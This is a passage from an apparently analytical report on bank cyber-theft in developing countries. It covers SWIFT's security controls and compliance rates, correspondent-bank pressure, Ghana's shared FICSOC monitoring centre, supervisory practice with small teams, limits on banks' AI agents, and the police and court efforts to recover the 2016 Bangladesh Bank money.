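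A second tool screens outgoing payments and holds any that break the bank's chosen rules until somebody confirms them through a separate channel. A third lets a bank ask the other banks handling a payment to stop or return it. SWIFT also runs a portal where it shares warnings and anonymised details of attacks.

The screening tool has become more valuable relative to the daily report, because by 2019 thieves were collecting the money within hours. A bank that reads its report the next morning may be too late to recall any of it. Screening helps only if the bank sets sensible rules and has someone available to confirm held payments, including at weekends.

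The CPMI, the central banks' payments committee, extended the same thinking beyond SWIFT in May 2018 with its strategy *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security*. Wholesale payments are large payments that banks make to each other, and an endpoint is where a bank's systems connect to a payment network. The strategy has seven parts: network operators and their members should understand the risks, set security requirements, make sure members meet them, have tools for preventing and detecting fraud, respond to fraud quickly, educate staff and share information, and keep adapting together as threats change.

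SWIFT's programme already covers most of this for its own network. The CPMI's strategy matters more for a country's own large-value payment system, which the central bank usually runs and which may have no comparable rules. But the CPMI can't force a central bank to act, and a central bank with few security staff may struggle to check both its own connections and its members'.

### Who complies?

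By the first deadline at the end of 2017, 89% of users had submitted an attestation (Swift). The share was 91% for 2019, according to Treasury News Network's *SWIFT publishes 2019 attestation rate for Customer Security Controls Framework*. It fell to 87% at the end of 2022 and 86% a year later, according to the National Bank of Belgium.

A bank can submit an attestation in which it reports that it breaks the rules. Of the users with a valid attestation at the end of 2022, 79% reported meeting every mandatory control. The figure for 2023 was 84%. If the 2023 figure is also a share of users with valid attestations, about 72% of all users both attested and reported full compliance that year.

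The rise from 79% to 84% may not reflect better security, because the 2023 version of the rules also let users declare compliance by ticking a single box. Some banks may have fixed their gaps that year, but others may have declared compliance just because it was easier to do so.

Users with independently assessed attestations sent about 99% of SWIFT's traffic in both years. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but it means the remaining users are mostly small. In 2022, 1% of traffic was roughly 450,000 messages a day, and the thieves in Dhaka needed only 35 orders. However, SWIFT had identified more than 1,100 of the remaining users that only receive messages and so can't send a false order.

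### Has theft by SWIFT message fallen?

SWIFT's 2019 report is the best public evidence on which banks were targeted. In every case SWIFT investigated over the previous 15 months, the target was a smaller bank, measured by the number of cross-border payments it made each day. Most of these banks were in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Large banks may have been harder to break into, or thieves may have expected small banks to have fewer people watching.

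Most of these attacks ended before the intruders reached the bank's payment systems, often because SWIFT and security companies had spotted the activity and identified the target. When thieves did send false payment orders, other banks in the chain stopped many of them. Thieves also made their orders smaller, presumably to avoid attention. Until early 2018 a false order was typically for 10 million dollars or more, but afterwards the average fell to between 250,000 and 2 million. With about ten orders per attack, thieves were still trying to steal 2.5 to 20 million dollars, enough to do serious damage to a small bank.

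A few thefts from this period became public. Banco de Chile lost about 10 million dollars in May 2018. In February 2019, Bank of Valletta in Malta closed its branches and cash machines after finding false transfers worth about 13 million euros. The Cosmos Bank theft of August 2018 also included a false SWIFT order for nearly 2 million dollars.

SWIFT told its overseers that from the start of 2021 to the end of 2023, no customer had reported an incident in which a fraudulent message went over the network. A year earlier, the National Bank of Belgium had made the stronger claim that no fraudulent messages "have been sent". The later wording is safer, because SWIFT depends largely on victims to tell it. A bank could keep a small theft quiet, especially if it got the money back. It would be harder to hide a theft of 81 million dollars for three years, so the record is good evidence that very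 large thefts stopped and weaker evidence about small ones.

### Did the thieves move to cryptocurrency?

SWIFT's rules may not be the main reason for the quiet years. The US indictment that charged three North Koreans with the bank thefts also accused them of stealing cryptocurrency. In February 2025 thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That was about 18 times what thieves kept from the six best-known SWIFT attacks between 2015 and early 2018. The Binance theft of October 2026 was about four times as large as Bybit's.

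No correspondent bank can block a cryptocurrency transfer, so a team with a limited number of skilled hackers would have good reason to attack crypto exchanges rather than banks, even if banks had not improved their security.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The amounts per order fell in 2018, years before the largest cryptocurrency thefts, which suggests that banks' checks were already making large orders too risky. Other criminals also kept robbing banks. OPERA1ER gained access to the SWIFT software at some of its victims, but its known thefts went through digital money platforms. It may have judged a SWIFT transfer too likely to fail, or found it easier to collect cash locally.

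Both explanations are probably partly right, since better security at banks also makes cryptocurrency exchanges look like easier targets. If exchanges become harder to rob, experienced thieves could return to banks, and the quiet years are weak evidence of how well a small bank would cope. Those years also came before AI agents could carry out most of a break-in.

### What the rules leave out

A bank can meet every SWIFT control and still lose money by another route. The controls don't cover domestic payment switches, card systems or mobile money, which carry most of ordinary customers' payments. Most of Cosmos Bank's losses came through cash machines. The outages in Lesotho and Ghana stopped domestic payments, which SWIFT's rules were never meant to protect.

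The rules also don't catch orders that were wrong before they reached SWIFT, such as the payments somebody redirected in the files of Uganda's finance ministry. A bank's main record-keeping systems typically fall outside the scope of the assessment, according to BDO, although the 2026 rules have begun to cover the links between those systems and SWIFT.

Self-reporting is a weakness even for the systems the rules cover. About half of the users with an independent assessment relied on their own staff for it. Internal auditors at a large bank may have independence and specialist knowledge, but at a small bank the assessor may work closely with the person under review and know less about the work. Hiring an outside assessor solves the problem of independence but not always that of expertise. The National Bank of Belgium reported complaints about cost overruns, assessments that grew beyond their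 intended scope, and uneven quality. SWIFT responded in 2023 by starting to certify assessors.

Much of the cost of meeting SWIFT's controls is the same whatever the size of the bank. If meeting and assessing them cost 30,000 dollars a year, a bank that sends 10,000 payments abroad each working day would pay about one cent per payment, while a bank that sends 20 would pay 6 dollars (these numbers are invented). BDO argues that the controls should be within reach of any organisation that handles financial transactions, but it also sells the assessments. SWIFT no longer requires an independent assessment for users who only receive messages, because it accepted that the yearly cost was high and the risk minimal.

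A small bank can reduce the work of meeting SWIFT's rules by connecting through an outside provider. It still has to make sure that the provider meets the rules, and it may not have the expertise to do so. Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam suspected that its attackers had got in through such a provider.

### Will correspondent banks drop weak clients?

Correspondent banks can put more pressure on a small bank than SWIFT does, because they can refuse its business. SWIFT reported in 2022 that requests to see other users' attestations had risen by 50% in a year. Yami Shimrah, who ran the programme's operations, said banks could use the data to decide which payments to hold for further checks, and some offered different tariffs to clients who met stricter requirements.

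Correspondents may go further and close the accounts of clients they consider unsafe. Small countries have already lost many correspondent banking links. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth worldwide between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Banks pulled back most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which often also have thin cyber defence capacity.

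This decline doesn't show that security rules drive correspondents away. It began six years before SWIFT's first controls, and banks usually explained it by the cost of checking for money laundering and sanctions breaches, or by low profits. There seems to be no public count of accounts that correspondents closed because of weak cybersecurity. But weak cybersecurity may be enough to make a correspondent drop a client that earns it little and already raises concerns about money laundering.

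If the client bank loses its only dollar account, its customers could be hurt more than they would be by a theft. The trader in Accra couldn't pay her German supplier through the bank. Her bank might send payments through a larger local bank, which would charge for the service and add another institution that could fail. Some customers would turn to informal channels that nobody screens.

The argument for letting correspondent banks apply pressure is that little else enforces the rules. SWIFT doesn't disconnect banks that break them, and many supervisors make little use of its reports. SWIFT credits the exchange of data between banks with driving attestation and compliance. A bank that knows its correspondent will ask about its controls has a reason to spend money on them before a theft.

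Both sides have a point, but a correspondent bank has an option between ignoring a weak client and dropping it. SWIFT found that the vast majority of false orders used a chain of banks that the victim had not used in the previous two years. The correspondent could therefore hold only those payments until somebody at the client bank confirmed them by phone. A small bank that sends 20 payments a day, one of them through a new chain, would need one call a day. The trader's first payment to Germany might arrive a few hours late, but her later ones would not be held.

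A correspondent could also cap the client's daily total and set a deadline for fixing particular gaps, closing the account only if the client ignored the deadline. Higher fees seem worse, because they take money from the banks that most need to spend it on security. Regulators in the rich countries where correspondents are based could help by stating that they accept these gradual measures, since a correspondent that fears a penalty for keeping a risky client will find it safer to close the account.

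### The 2026 rules and AI

SWIFT's response to the most advanced AI models adds no controls specific to AI. According to BDO, SWIFT wants users to apply existing controls faster and more consistently, and its own plan includes exploring AI for defence and assuming that intruders may already be inside. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, sees significant opportunities for defenders in these models, including faster threat detection and incident response. Demarchi told Eurofi that SWIFT's customers were already using AI-enhanced tools to detect fraud.

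Relying on the existing controls makes sense for most banks, because the weaknesses that AI agents have exploited so far are mostly old ones. The timetable for new controls is harder to justify. SWIFT normally gives users up to 18 months to prepare for a new control, and often introduces it as advisory first. If the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. SWIFT can issue emergency changes but rarely does. A shorter timetable would be hardest on small banks, so SWIFT would have to help them meet it.

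SWIFT's overseers may soon be able to press harder for such changes. They have relied on persuasion until now, but a Belgian law passed in 2025 gives them enforceable powers over SWIFT, including on cyber resilience. In *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2025), Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium expected the law to take effect in early 2026. Countries with thin cyber defence capacity will have little say in how the overseers use these powers, because the central banks of large economies lead the oversight and seats in the wider forum depend on message traffic and CPMI membership.

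The main technical change in 2026 concerns the links between a bank's SWIFT system and its other software, where an intruder could alter a payment before it becomes a SWIFT message. Banks must now protect new links with strong encryption, but SWIFT doesn't expect to require this for existing links until the 2028 version of its rules. Banks with the oldest systems will probably have the most unprotected links, so they will probably be the last to benefit. Banks can protect old links sooner, and one that can afford to protect only one before 2028 should probably choose the link that carries its largest payments.

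## Can countries share the work of watching and responding?

SWIFT's rules leave each bank to monitor its own systems, which few small banks can afford to do at night. If banks shared the work, each would pay less, and a bank that was attacked could warn the others. Ghana's commercial banks have shared a monitoring centre since 2023, but some still had week-long outages in November 2026.

### The cost of a night shift

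An employee who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes almost five people. Filling two seats, so that one person can keep watching while the other phones for help, takes ten. A small bank needs almost as many people as a large one. A bank with 5,000 employees can easily hire ten more, but at a rural bank that now has 40, the ten new hires would make up a fifth of the workforce.

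The table applies this to Ghana's 23 commercial banks. The pay of 20,000 dollars a year and the staffing levels are invented.

| Arrangement | People | Yearly pay (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank fills two seats around the clock | 230 | 4.6 million |
| One shared centre fills six seats | 29 | 0.6 million |
| One shared centre, plus two engineers on call at each bank | 75 | 1.5 million |

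The cost of the second arrangement is unrealistically low. Staff at a shared centre may see that a bank's server is behaving oddly, but they can't tell whether a technician is repairing it, and somebody at the bank has to be able to switch the server off. The third arrangement allows for this and still costs about a third as much as separate teams.

Shared warnings can be valuable even if they don't reduce the number of staff needed. Banks use much of the same software, so a flaw that one bank discovers probably exists at others. A bank that catches a false payment can also tell the others which account it was going to. Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam had this kind of information two months before the Bangladesh theft but did not share it.

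### Ghana's monitoring centre

The Bank of Ghana began work on its Financial Industry Command Security Operations Centre (FICSOC) in 2019 and opened it in May 2023. The central bank paid for and owns the centre, and a Ghanaian company, Virtual InfoSec Africa, built it. Every commercial bank was connected to the centre by April 2023 and was receiving its alerts, according to the Presidency of Ghana's *Vice President Commissions Bank Of Ghana’s State-Of The Art Cybersecurity Infrastructure* (2023).

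FICSOC monitors network traffic and computer logs at the 23 banks and the central bank, according to AFI, the network of financial regulators. It has an identical backup site 150 kilometres away and another with half the capacity. A 2020 act gives the centre legal backing by making the central bank the lead response team for the whole financial industry, including insurers and pension funds.

A central bank directive requires all financial institutions to run their own security operations centres as well. In the example above, the banks would need 230 people and the shared centre another 29. FICSOC therefore gives Ghana's banks a second layer of defence but doesn't reduce what they spend on their own centres. At the opening, Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia stressed that each institution remained responsible for its own security.

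It makes sense for a large bank to have its own monitoring centre as well as the shared one, because otherwise it would have no monitoring if the shared centre failed. But Ghana's 155 rural banks and savings and loans companies would need 1,550 people to staff their own centres on the same pattern. Gaidosch and colleagues would let institutions buy monitoring from an outside company instead, or at least do the basic work of detecting and handling incidents. Small lenders have the most to gain from sharing, yet Ghana connected the commercial banks first. AFI reported that the central bank was working to add smaller institutions and mobile money operators.

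Public evidence of FICSOC's results is thin. In an opinion article written after a study visit, an AFI manager credits the centre with helping to deal with two zero-day threats and several other vulnerabilities. The article doesn't identify the threats or estimate the harm they could have done. It suggests that the centre has sent useful warnings, but doesn't show how many attacks the centre has stopped.

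The central bank is extending FICSOC to institutions under the pensions, insurance and securities regulators. The governor, Johnson Asiama, said in November 2026 that this expansion would connect about 900 institutions, according to Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana orders immediate rollout of smart fraud monitoring tools*. The expansion was still under way when he spoke, though some press reports gave 900 as the number already covered.

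Growth on this scale could overwhelm the staff. Suppose each institution sends three alerts a day and each alert takes a person ten minutes. Alerts from 23 banks would take less than 12 hours of work a day, but alerts from 900 institutions would take 450. Keeping six people on shift around the clock provides only 144 hours. The centre would have to hire many more people or have software do most of the sorting, a defensive use of AI that Adrian and colleagues describe.

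### Other ways to share

Sri Lanka chose a different host for FinCSIRT, its financial sector response team. The central bank set the team up with the national CERT and the banks' association, and it works from LankaClear, the company that runs the country's interbank payment network. A bank that has made an embarrassing mistake may find it easier to call a team that its own association helped create than one inside the authority that licenses it. But such a team can probably only advise banks, so it needs the central bank's help to compel them.

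Eight West African countries go further and share a currency, a central bank (the BCEAO) and a regional commission that supervises their banks. If each country had its own supervisor with two cyber specialists, each pair would have to cover every kind of cyber risk. One regional supervisor could put the same 16 people in a single unit and have some of them work only on suppliers or payment systems. But the countries' banks also settle payments through shared systems, so an attack like the one on Lesotho's central bank could stop interbank payments in all eight countries at once.

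The Africa Cybersecurity Resource Centre, a non-profit in Dakar that started with development bank money, offers security services to institutions that serve poorer customers. It comes closest to what a rural lender needs, since it can do work that the lender can't afford to do. Lenders must choose to use it, so it may miss those that have thought least about security.

AfricaCERT and CRISP do a narrower job, and neither can order a commercial bank to act. AfricaCERT is an association of response teams, so a team in Accra can find the right person to call in Nairobi. CRISP is a platform that ASEAN central banks use to exchange warnings.

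Regional warnings can also be slow, because they pass through several institutions. A bank tells its central bank, which posts a warning for other central banks to read and pass on to their own banks. If each step takes half a working day, the warning arrives after two working days. That would have been soon enough against OPERA1ER, the gang that usually spent months inside a network, but too slow against an AI agent that can take over a network in five hours.

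Many countries would also have little to share on a regional platform, because a central bank can't report attacks it hasn't heard about. Most of the emerging and developing economies that Gaidosch and colleagues' IMF teams advised had no framework for reporting cyber incidents and no network for sharing information among the agencies involved.

### What a supervisor with two specialists can ask for

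Gaidosch and colleagues think a supervisor's presence and thoroughness probably matter more than the wording of its rules. They also advise supervisors not to collect information they can't evaluate. This is good advice for a very small team, because a 300-page security audit is no use if nobody reads it.

**Incident reporting.** A bank should report a serious incident promptly, say which services it affects, and send updates until they are working again. Gaidosch and colleagues recommend a secure reporting channel that somebody monitors whenever it is open. Staffing it day and night would take about five people, so a small authority could send night calls to a shared centre or an on-call specialist. It could also adopt the common reporting format that the Financial Stability Board published in 2025, to make its reports easier to compare with a neighbour's.

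**Testing.** In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a bank with its permission. Gaidosch and colleagues suggest testing the largest banks at least once a year, and small ones less often or more narrowly. The supervisor needs only a summary, a list of the problems and a plan for fixing them. In the most demanding tests, the testers use real attackers' methods on live systems, while a small group at the bank is ready to stop the test before it causes an outage. Good testers are scarce, even in countries that set standards for them, so a small country may have to hire them from abroad.

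Each bank should list its main technology suppliers and write contracts that let the supervisor inspect them. Such clauses could help the many authorities that have no clear legal power to inspect suppliers, although a small bank may struggle to get one from a large foreign company. The lists are useful even without inspections. If 23 banks each name 20 suppliers, one person with a spreadsheet can find the few that recur. Gaidosch and colleagues report that partial maps of this kind have proved useful.

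**Recovery drills.** Banks should test their recovery plans at least once a year and regularly restore data from their backups. Gaidosch and colleagues also recommend keeping copies of critical data in separate places and considering a format that nobody can alter, to protect against ransomware. In a simpler drill, managers talk through an invented attack. Afterwards, each weakness needs a named person to fix it and a deadline. The IMF has helped run several of these exercises and found significant room for improvement every time.

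Two specialists who can't check all of this at every bank can still do what Gaidosch and colleagues call a thematic review, which checks one thing at all of them. They might watch each of 23 banks restore the previous day's balances from a backup. At half a day per bank, this would take about 12 working days, compared with almost two years for full examinations. They would also write one report instead of 23.

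A supervisor can also make banks pay for some of the security checks. Australia's regulator required the firms it supervises to hire independent auditors, who found that many firms did not regularly review or test their incident response plans. The IMF paper credits the audits with significant improvements, but Australia has plenty of auditors. In a country with few, the audits could be as uneven as some of SWIFT's assessments.

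Countries can also share the work of writing rules. The IMF offers a model regulation, a guide for examiners and a standard list of documents to request before visiting a bank. Its cyber missions to Africa rose from 8 in 2022 to 18 in 2024. Each country still has to adapt the model regulation, but starting from it leaves a team of two specialists more time to visit banks.

### Limits on AI agents

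Supervisors also have to decide what banks may let their own AI systems do. At a conference on 18 November 2026, Rakiya Yusuf, who heads payments supervision at Nigeria's central bank, said banks should never give AI "more access, authority, or autonomy than the implementing institutions can safely manage". She also called for tighter control over who and what can log in, human oversight, and checks on AI suppliers. EconoTimes, which reported the quotation, took it from the newspaper BusinessDay and had not checked it against a recording.

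This advice is sensible but hard for an examiner to enforce, because a bank can always claim that it manages its AI safely. Some narrower requirements are easier to check. A bank could name the employee responsible for each agent, keep a record of everything the agent does, and show an examiner that it can switch the agent off and keep operating without it. Banks already have to review employees' access regularly, and could review the agents' access at the same time.

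In the September speech that Ujah reported, Yusuf also recommended stronger monitoring centres that watch the whole financial system. If such a centre used AI agents that could act inside many banks, her warning would apply even more strongly, since one misused agent could disrupt all those banks.

### Will banks report their own break-ins?

Sharing depends on banks admitting to incidents that could drive customers away. The Ghanaian banks that told customers they were doing maintenance may have told the central bank more, but a bank that fears for its reputation has a reason to withhold information from both.

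According to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the central bank holds that institutions must bear all their operational losses. This gives a bank good reason to protect itself but little reason to warn its rivals, since they bear the losses if it stays silent. Voluntary sharing will therefore probably produce too few warnings, and supervisors need to make reporting compulsory, as Asiama did for unauthorised transfers during the attacks.

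A duty to report incidents is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a bank has broken it. Ghana's FICSOC has an advantage over a purely voluntary network because it reads the banks' logs and can notice an incident that a bank has not reported. But FICSOC belongs to the authority that can punish the banks, so they may be reluctant to let it see everything. A supervisor could promise not to use a prompt report as grounds for a fine, while keeping the power to act if the bank doesn't fix the problem.

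The centre can leave the victim's name out of its warnings, but this works less well in a country with five banks, where the others will probably guess which one was attacked. The centre also needs to warn banks privately before it tells the public, because attackers who learn of an investigation may change their methods, as the OPERA1ER group did.

### A shared centre as a target

An intruder who gets into a centre that collects logs from every bank can learn a lot about all of them. Gaidosch and colleagues warn of this danger with penetration tests, whose full reports describe exactly how to break into a bank. They advise supervisors to read these reports at the bank and not to keep copies. They also note that even large and supposedly well-protected authorities get hacked, citing a US bank regulator whose email was compromised.

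Central banks in Africa are not much safer as hosts. At a meeting of African regulators, AFI learned that five of these banks had reported attacks and data breaches, and that some had lost money or had to interrupt their work. FICSOC's backup sites should keep it running through a fire or a power cut, but they don't prevent theft, and every site that holds copies of the data also has to be protected.

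The danger from an intruder in the centre depends on what the centre can do as well as on what data it holds. If it can only receive data, the intruder could spy on the banks or hide an attack from the centre's staff, but couldn't use the connection to enter the banks' computers. If its staff can log in to those computers, one stolen password could open many of them. A country with few defenders should choose a receive-only centre and accept that each bank must make its own repairs. The centre should delete logs once investigators no longer need them.

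With these precautions, the risk seems worth taking for small banks. They already run many of the systems an attacker wants, often with nobody monitoring them, and a centre that only receives data adds little to what the attacker can reach.

### When everyone is hit at once

Pooling works best when attacks come one at a time. If thieves try the same method on a different bank each night and the first bank reports it by morning, the other 22 have time to prepare. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to make attackers more likely to hit many institutions through the same flaw within a short time. In the extreme case, attackers strike all 23 banks on the same night, and no bank can warn the others beforehand.

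Even then, a fast centre could help. In the UK's test on a simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra took from about five hours to more than 15 to gain control. If real attacks varied as much, and one bank noticed after three hours, a warning sent within minutes could still reach the other banks before the intruders had control. A warning sent the next morning would reach many of them too late.

Countries can share warnings more easily than responders, who can help only a few banks at a time. A team of six working in pairs can help three banks, but in Ghana eight commercial banks were still working to restore their online services almost a week after the first outages. Large banks will argue that they should get help first because they have more customers, so the authorities should settle the order in an exercise before an attack. They could reserve one pair for small lenders, which have the fewest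 staff of their own.

Neighbouring countries face the same problem if they use the same software or telecoms company. A country could reduce the risk by also making an agreement with a more distant partner, whose banks are less likely to be in trouble on the same day. Foreign responders would need permission to see customers' data, which would be slow to arrange during an attack.

### What Ghana's centre did not prevent

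In November 2026 Ghana already had FICSOC, a security operations centre for the financial sector of the kind many countries are considering, and its central bank had issued a new security directive earlier that year. FICSOC did not prevent the disruption, but an early alert from it could have led the authorities to suspend services before thieves moved more money.

The emergency measures included an order to monitor transactions and a 24-hour team with its own phone lines, which suggests that neither was in place before. Monitoring transactions is a separate job from watching network traffic, because a payment that a thief orders with a valid password may look normal to the centre. If the phone lines were new, a bank that discovered a false transfer on a Saturday night may have had no obvious number to call.

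The centre's coverage also had a gap in the links between banks and payment companies, where officials seemed most worried. The centre monitored banks but not yet mobile money operators when AFI described it. The authorities had to bring the missing parties together during the crisis. Ghanaian Times' *Cyber Security Authority assures public of coordinated response* (2026) reported that by 29 November the Cyber Security Authority was working with telecoms and payment companies as well as the banks.

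Recovery was the other weakness. The president of CSEAG, a Ghanaian cybersecurity association, blamed the banks' slow recovery on their failure to test their response plans (*Banks’ slow recovery from cyberattacks exposes failure to test incident response plans*, 2026). This is plausible, since the same failure was common in Australia. But the banks were also waiting for permission to reconnect, so some of the delay may have been deliberate caution. He also thought Ghana was not fully equipped to prevent a repeat (*Ghana not fully equipped to prevent repeat of banking cyberattacks*, 2026). Even if a monitoring centre alerts a bank to an intruder, the bank still has to rebuild its own systems.

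Before another country copies FICSOC, it should ask the Bank of Ghana when the first bank noticed the attack, when the centre found out, and when the last bank received the warning. If the warning took minutes, the centre worked, and the money would be better spent on recovery and on connecting payment companies. If it took a day, a staffed phone line and a list of night-time contacts would be a cheaper first step.

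## Can the police and the courts catch the attackers and recover the money?

A bank that discovers a theft too late to stop the payment has to rely on the police and the courts to get its money back. Bangladesh Bank has been trying for more than ten years and has recovered less than a fifth of the $81 million that thieves sent to Manila in 2016. Police in Africa now arrest more than a thousand cybercrime suspects in a single operation, but few of the published cases involve break-ins at banks.

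### The money in Manila and Sri Lanka

The stolen dollars were converted to pesos and went to three casinos, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not cover casinos until 2017, so the casinos had no duty to report suspicious gamblers. The Philippine government recovered about 15 million dollars from the owner of one casino and handed it to Bangladesh. The other 66.4 million is still missing. RCBC, the bank that held the thieves' accounts, returned 68,000 dollars within two weeks of the theft, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025).

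Bangladesh got back all of the 20 million dollars sent to Sri Lanka, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). Banks had questioned that payment before the payee could spend it, so nobody had to trace the money. In Manila, by contrast, RCBC credited the accounts and let the money be moved out.

Some of the Manila money could probably have been saved even after Bangladesh Bank's late warning. About 58.2 million dollars moved to accounts under fictitious names after RCBC had received requests to stop payment, according to a Bangladesh Bank statement reported by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. If that is right, about 23 million had gone before the warning arrived, so more money was lost through the slow reaction in Manila than through the late warning from Dhaka. Freezing the accounts at once would then have saved about four times as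 much as a decade of investigations and lawsuits has recovered from the Philippines. The 58.2 million figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and RCBC denies liability.

### One conviction and a hundred delays

In 2019 a court in Makati, part of Manila, convicted Maia Deguito, the manager of the RCBC branch there, of money laundering. Prosecutors had indicted nobody else, according to *US Court warns PH defendants in Bangladesh heist to answer raps*, a 2024 article in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. Bangladesh's police, however, have spoken of convicted RCBC "officials", in the plural.

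In August 2016 the Philippine central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos (about 21 million dollars at the time). RCBC (2026) states in its audited accounts that it paid in full and that this did not affect its operations. The fine was larger than the sum Bangladesh has recovered from Manila, but it did not compensate the victim.

Bangladesh's own criminal case has barely moved. The central bank filed it in March 2016 without naming a suspect, and the court is still waiting for the police report. The police had missed 72 deadlines by June 2023, according to OCCRP's *Bangladesh* (2023), and they missed the hundredth on 25 November 2026. The next deadline is 30 December. In June the police sent the attorney general a draft charge sheet with 64 names, but the delays have continued. If some of those people did help the thieves, they have had ten years to hide money and agree on their stories.

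### The lawsuits

Bangladesh Bank first sued in a US federal court in 2019, but failed to make its case under a law against organised crime. In May 2020 it filed a new suit in a New York state court against RCBC, casinos and others.

The court dismissed the claims against the casinos in April 2022 for lack of jurisdiction, but the claims against RCBC survived. The Business Standard's *Bangladesh loses NY lawsuit over $81m cyber heist* (2022) mistakenly reported the dismissal as the end of the whole case. In New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank vs. Rizal Commercial Banking* (2023), the judge explained that the earlier motions concerned the laundering of the money, whereas RCBC's concerned the theft itself, which took place in New York. The court also treated RCBC's use of correspondent accounts in New York as doing business in the state.

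This reasoning could help other victims. A bank that receives stolen dollars often has a correspondent account in New York, so a foreign central bank may be able to sue it there. The people who collect the cash usually have no such connection to New York.

Court-ordered mediation failed in May 2023. In February 2024 an appeals court dismissed three claims based on conversion (wrongly taking or keeping somebody else's property) and dropped four RCBC officers from the case. The other claims can go ahead. Lawyers began questioning witnesses under oath in May 2025 and had not finished by March 2026.

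Bangladesh Bank overstated the 2024 ruling when it described it as holding RCBC accountable. When a court decides whether to dismiss a case, it asks only whether the allegations would justify a claim if they were true, and leaves the proof for later. RCBC says only that the documents exchanged so far do "not clearly establish" that its officers or directors took part in the alleged wrongdoing or knew of it. Since a court has already convicted the branch manager, much of the case will probably depend on what people above her knew.

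In the Makati civil case, RCBC sued Bangladesh Bank for damaging RCBC's reputation. As the defendant, Bangladesh Bank would recover no money even if it won completely. The judge has had to decide whether Bangladesh Bank received the court papers properly and whether it has immunity as part of a foreign state. The immunity question has been awaiting a ruling since February 2024.

### The confiscation order

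On 18 September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC under Bangladesh's money laundering law. The police had argued that RCBC as a company, and not only its staff, had laundered the money. According to UNB, they relied partly on evidence and witness statements that the Philippine government had supplied through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one country gathers evidence for another.

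Collecting the money is much harder. A Dhaka court cannot take money from a bank in Manila, so unless RCBC has property in Bangladesh, the Philippine authorities would have to enforce the order. The stolen money left RCBC in 2016, so the bank would have to pay out of its own funds. RCBC can also object that the order covers the full 81 million dollars, although Bangladesh has already recovered about 15 million.

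RCBC does not seem to expect to pay soon. Its 2025 financial statements came out almost six months after the order. Their note on the theft doesn't mention the order, even though 81 million dollars would be roughly 45% of the bank's profit that year, at about 59 pesos to the dollar. The New York case looks like Bangladesh's better chance, because RCBC needs its bank accounts there and could not easily ignore a judgment.

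### Interpol's operations

Interpol passes intelligence to national police and coordinates their work, but it cannot make arrests itself. Its Operation Nervone targeted OPERA1ER, the group that robbed banks and mobile money companies across Africa. Police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested a suspected senior member in early June 2023, according to The Record's *Top suspect in OPERA1ER cybercrime operation arrested in Africa*. Interpol called the operation a significant blow to the group. The arrest came about five years after the first known attacks and seven months after Group-IB published its report on them.

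Interpol's larger operations cover many kinds of online crime at once. The table uses figures from Interpol's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025), *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025) and *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026).

| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered (US dollars) |
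|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 18 in Africa, and the UK | 1,209 | 97.4 million |
| Sentinel | October to November 2025 | 19 in Africa | 574 | About 3 million |
| Serengeti III | June to August 2026 | 20 in Africa, and the US | 1,462 | Over 105 million |

Sentinel included the case of a ransomware attack on a Ghanaian financial institution, for which police arrested several suspects. Break-ins at banks are otherwise hard to find in these operations. *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main cases in Serengeti III, none of which is a break-in at a bank. They include fake investments sold to pensioners in Asia, a malicious loan app in Tanzania and illegal cryptocurrency mining in Angola. The operation's 65,929 victims lost more than $385 million, an average of about $5,800 each, which looks more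 like fraud against individuals and small companies than theft from banks. Another operation in 2026, against West African organised crime groups, led to 58 arrests and also had no obvious connection to bank break-ins (Interpol, *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups*, 2026).

The operations may still protect banks indirectly. In Serengeti III, Nigerian police arrested a man who had collected stolen software login details and about 2.1 million email addresses. The thefts from Bangladesh Bank and OPERA1ER's victims began with deceptive emails, so a criminal with such a list could sell bank thieves the means to break in.

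Franck Kié, a cybersecurity consultant, sees the 2026 results as a sign that cooperation is working and that police increasingly track down and arrest cybercriminals, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). He also thinks AI has multiplied what those criminals can do. The rise in arrests between the two summer operations supports his first point, but it doesn't show that crime is falling, since police also arrest more people when there are more criminals to find. The money recovered in Serengeti III equals a little over a quarter of the losses that investigators linked to the operation, but some of it may have come from other crimes, and it may not all have been returned to victims.

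### The first few hours

The Sentinel case most useful to banks involved an oil company in Senegal. Fraudsters got into its email system, posed as executives and ordered a transfer of 7.9 million dollars. The authorities froze the destination accounts before anyone could withdraw the money. The freeze saved more than twice as much as the entire month-long operation recovered. In Cameroon, the authorities froze an account within hours of a more ordinary fraud over vehicle sales.

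A receiving bank may hesitate to freeze an account on a warning from a foreign bank it doesn't know, because its own customer could sue if the warning is wrong. A country could let banks hold a suspicious incoming payment for, say, 72 hours, and protect them from lawsuits if they act in good faith. An honest business would sometimes wait three days for its money. To limit that harm, the law could apply only to large payments and require a court order for any longer freeze. The police and the financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, would also need somebody on duty at weekends.

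### What the treaties do

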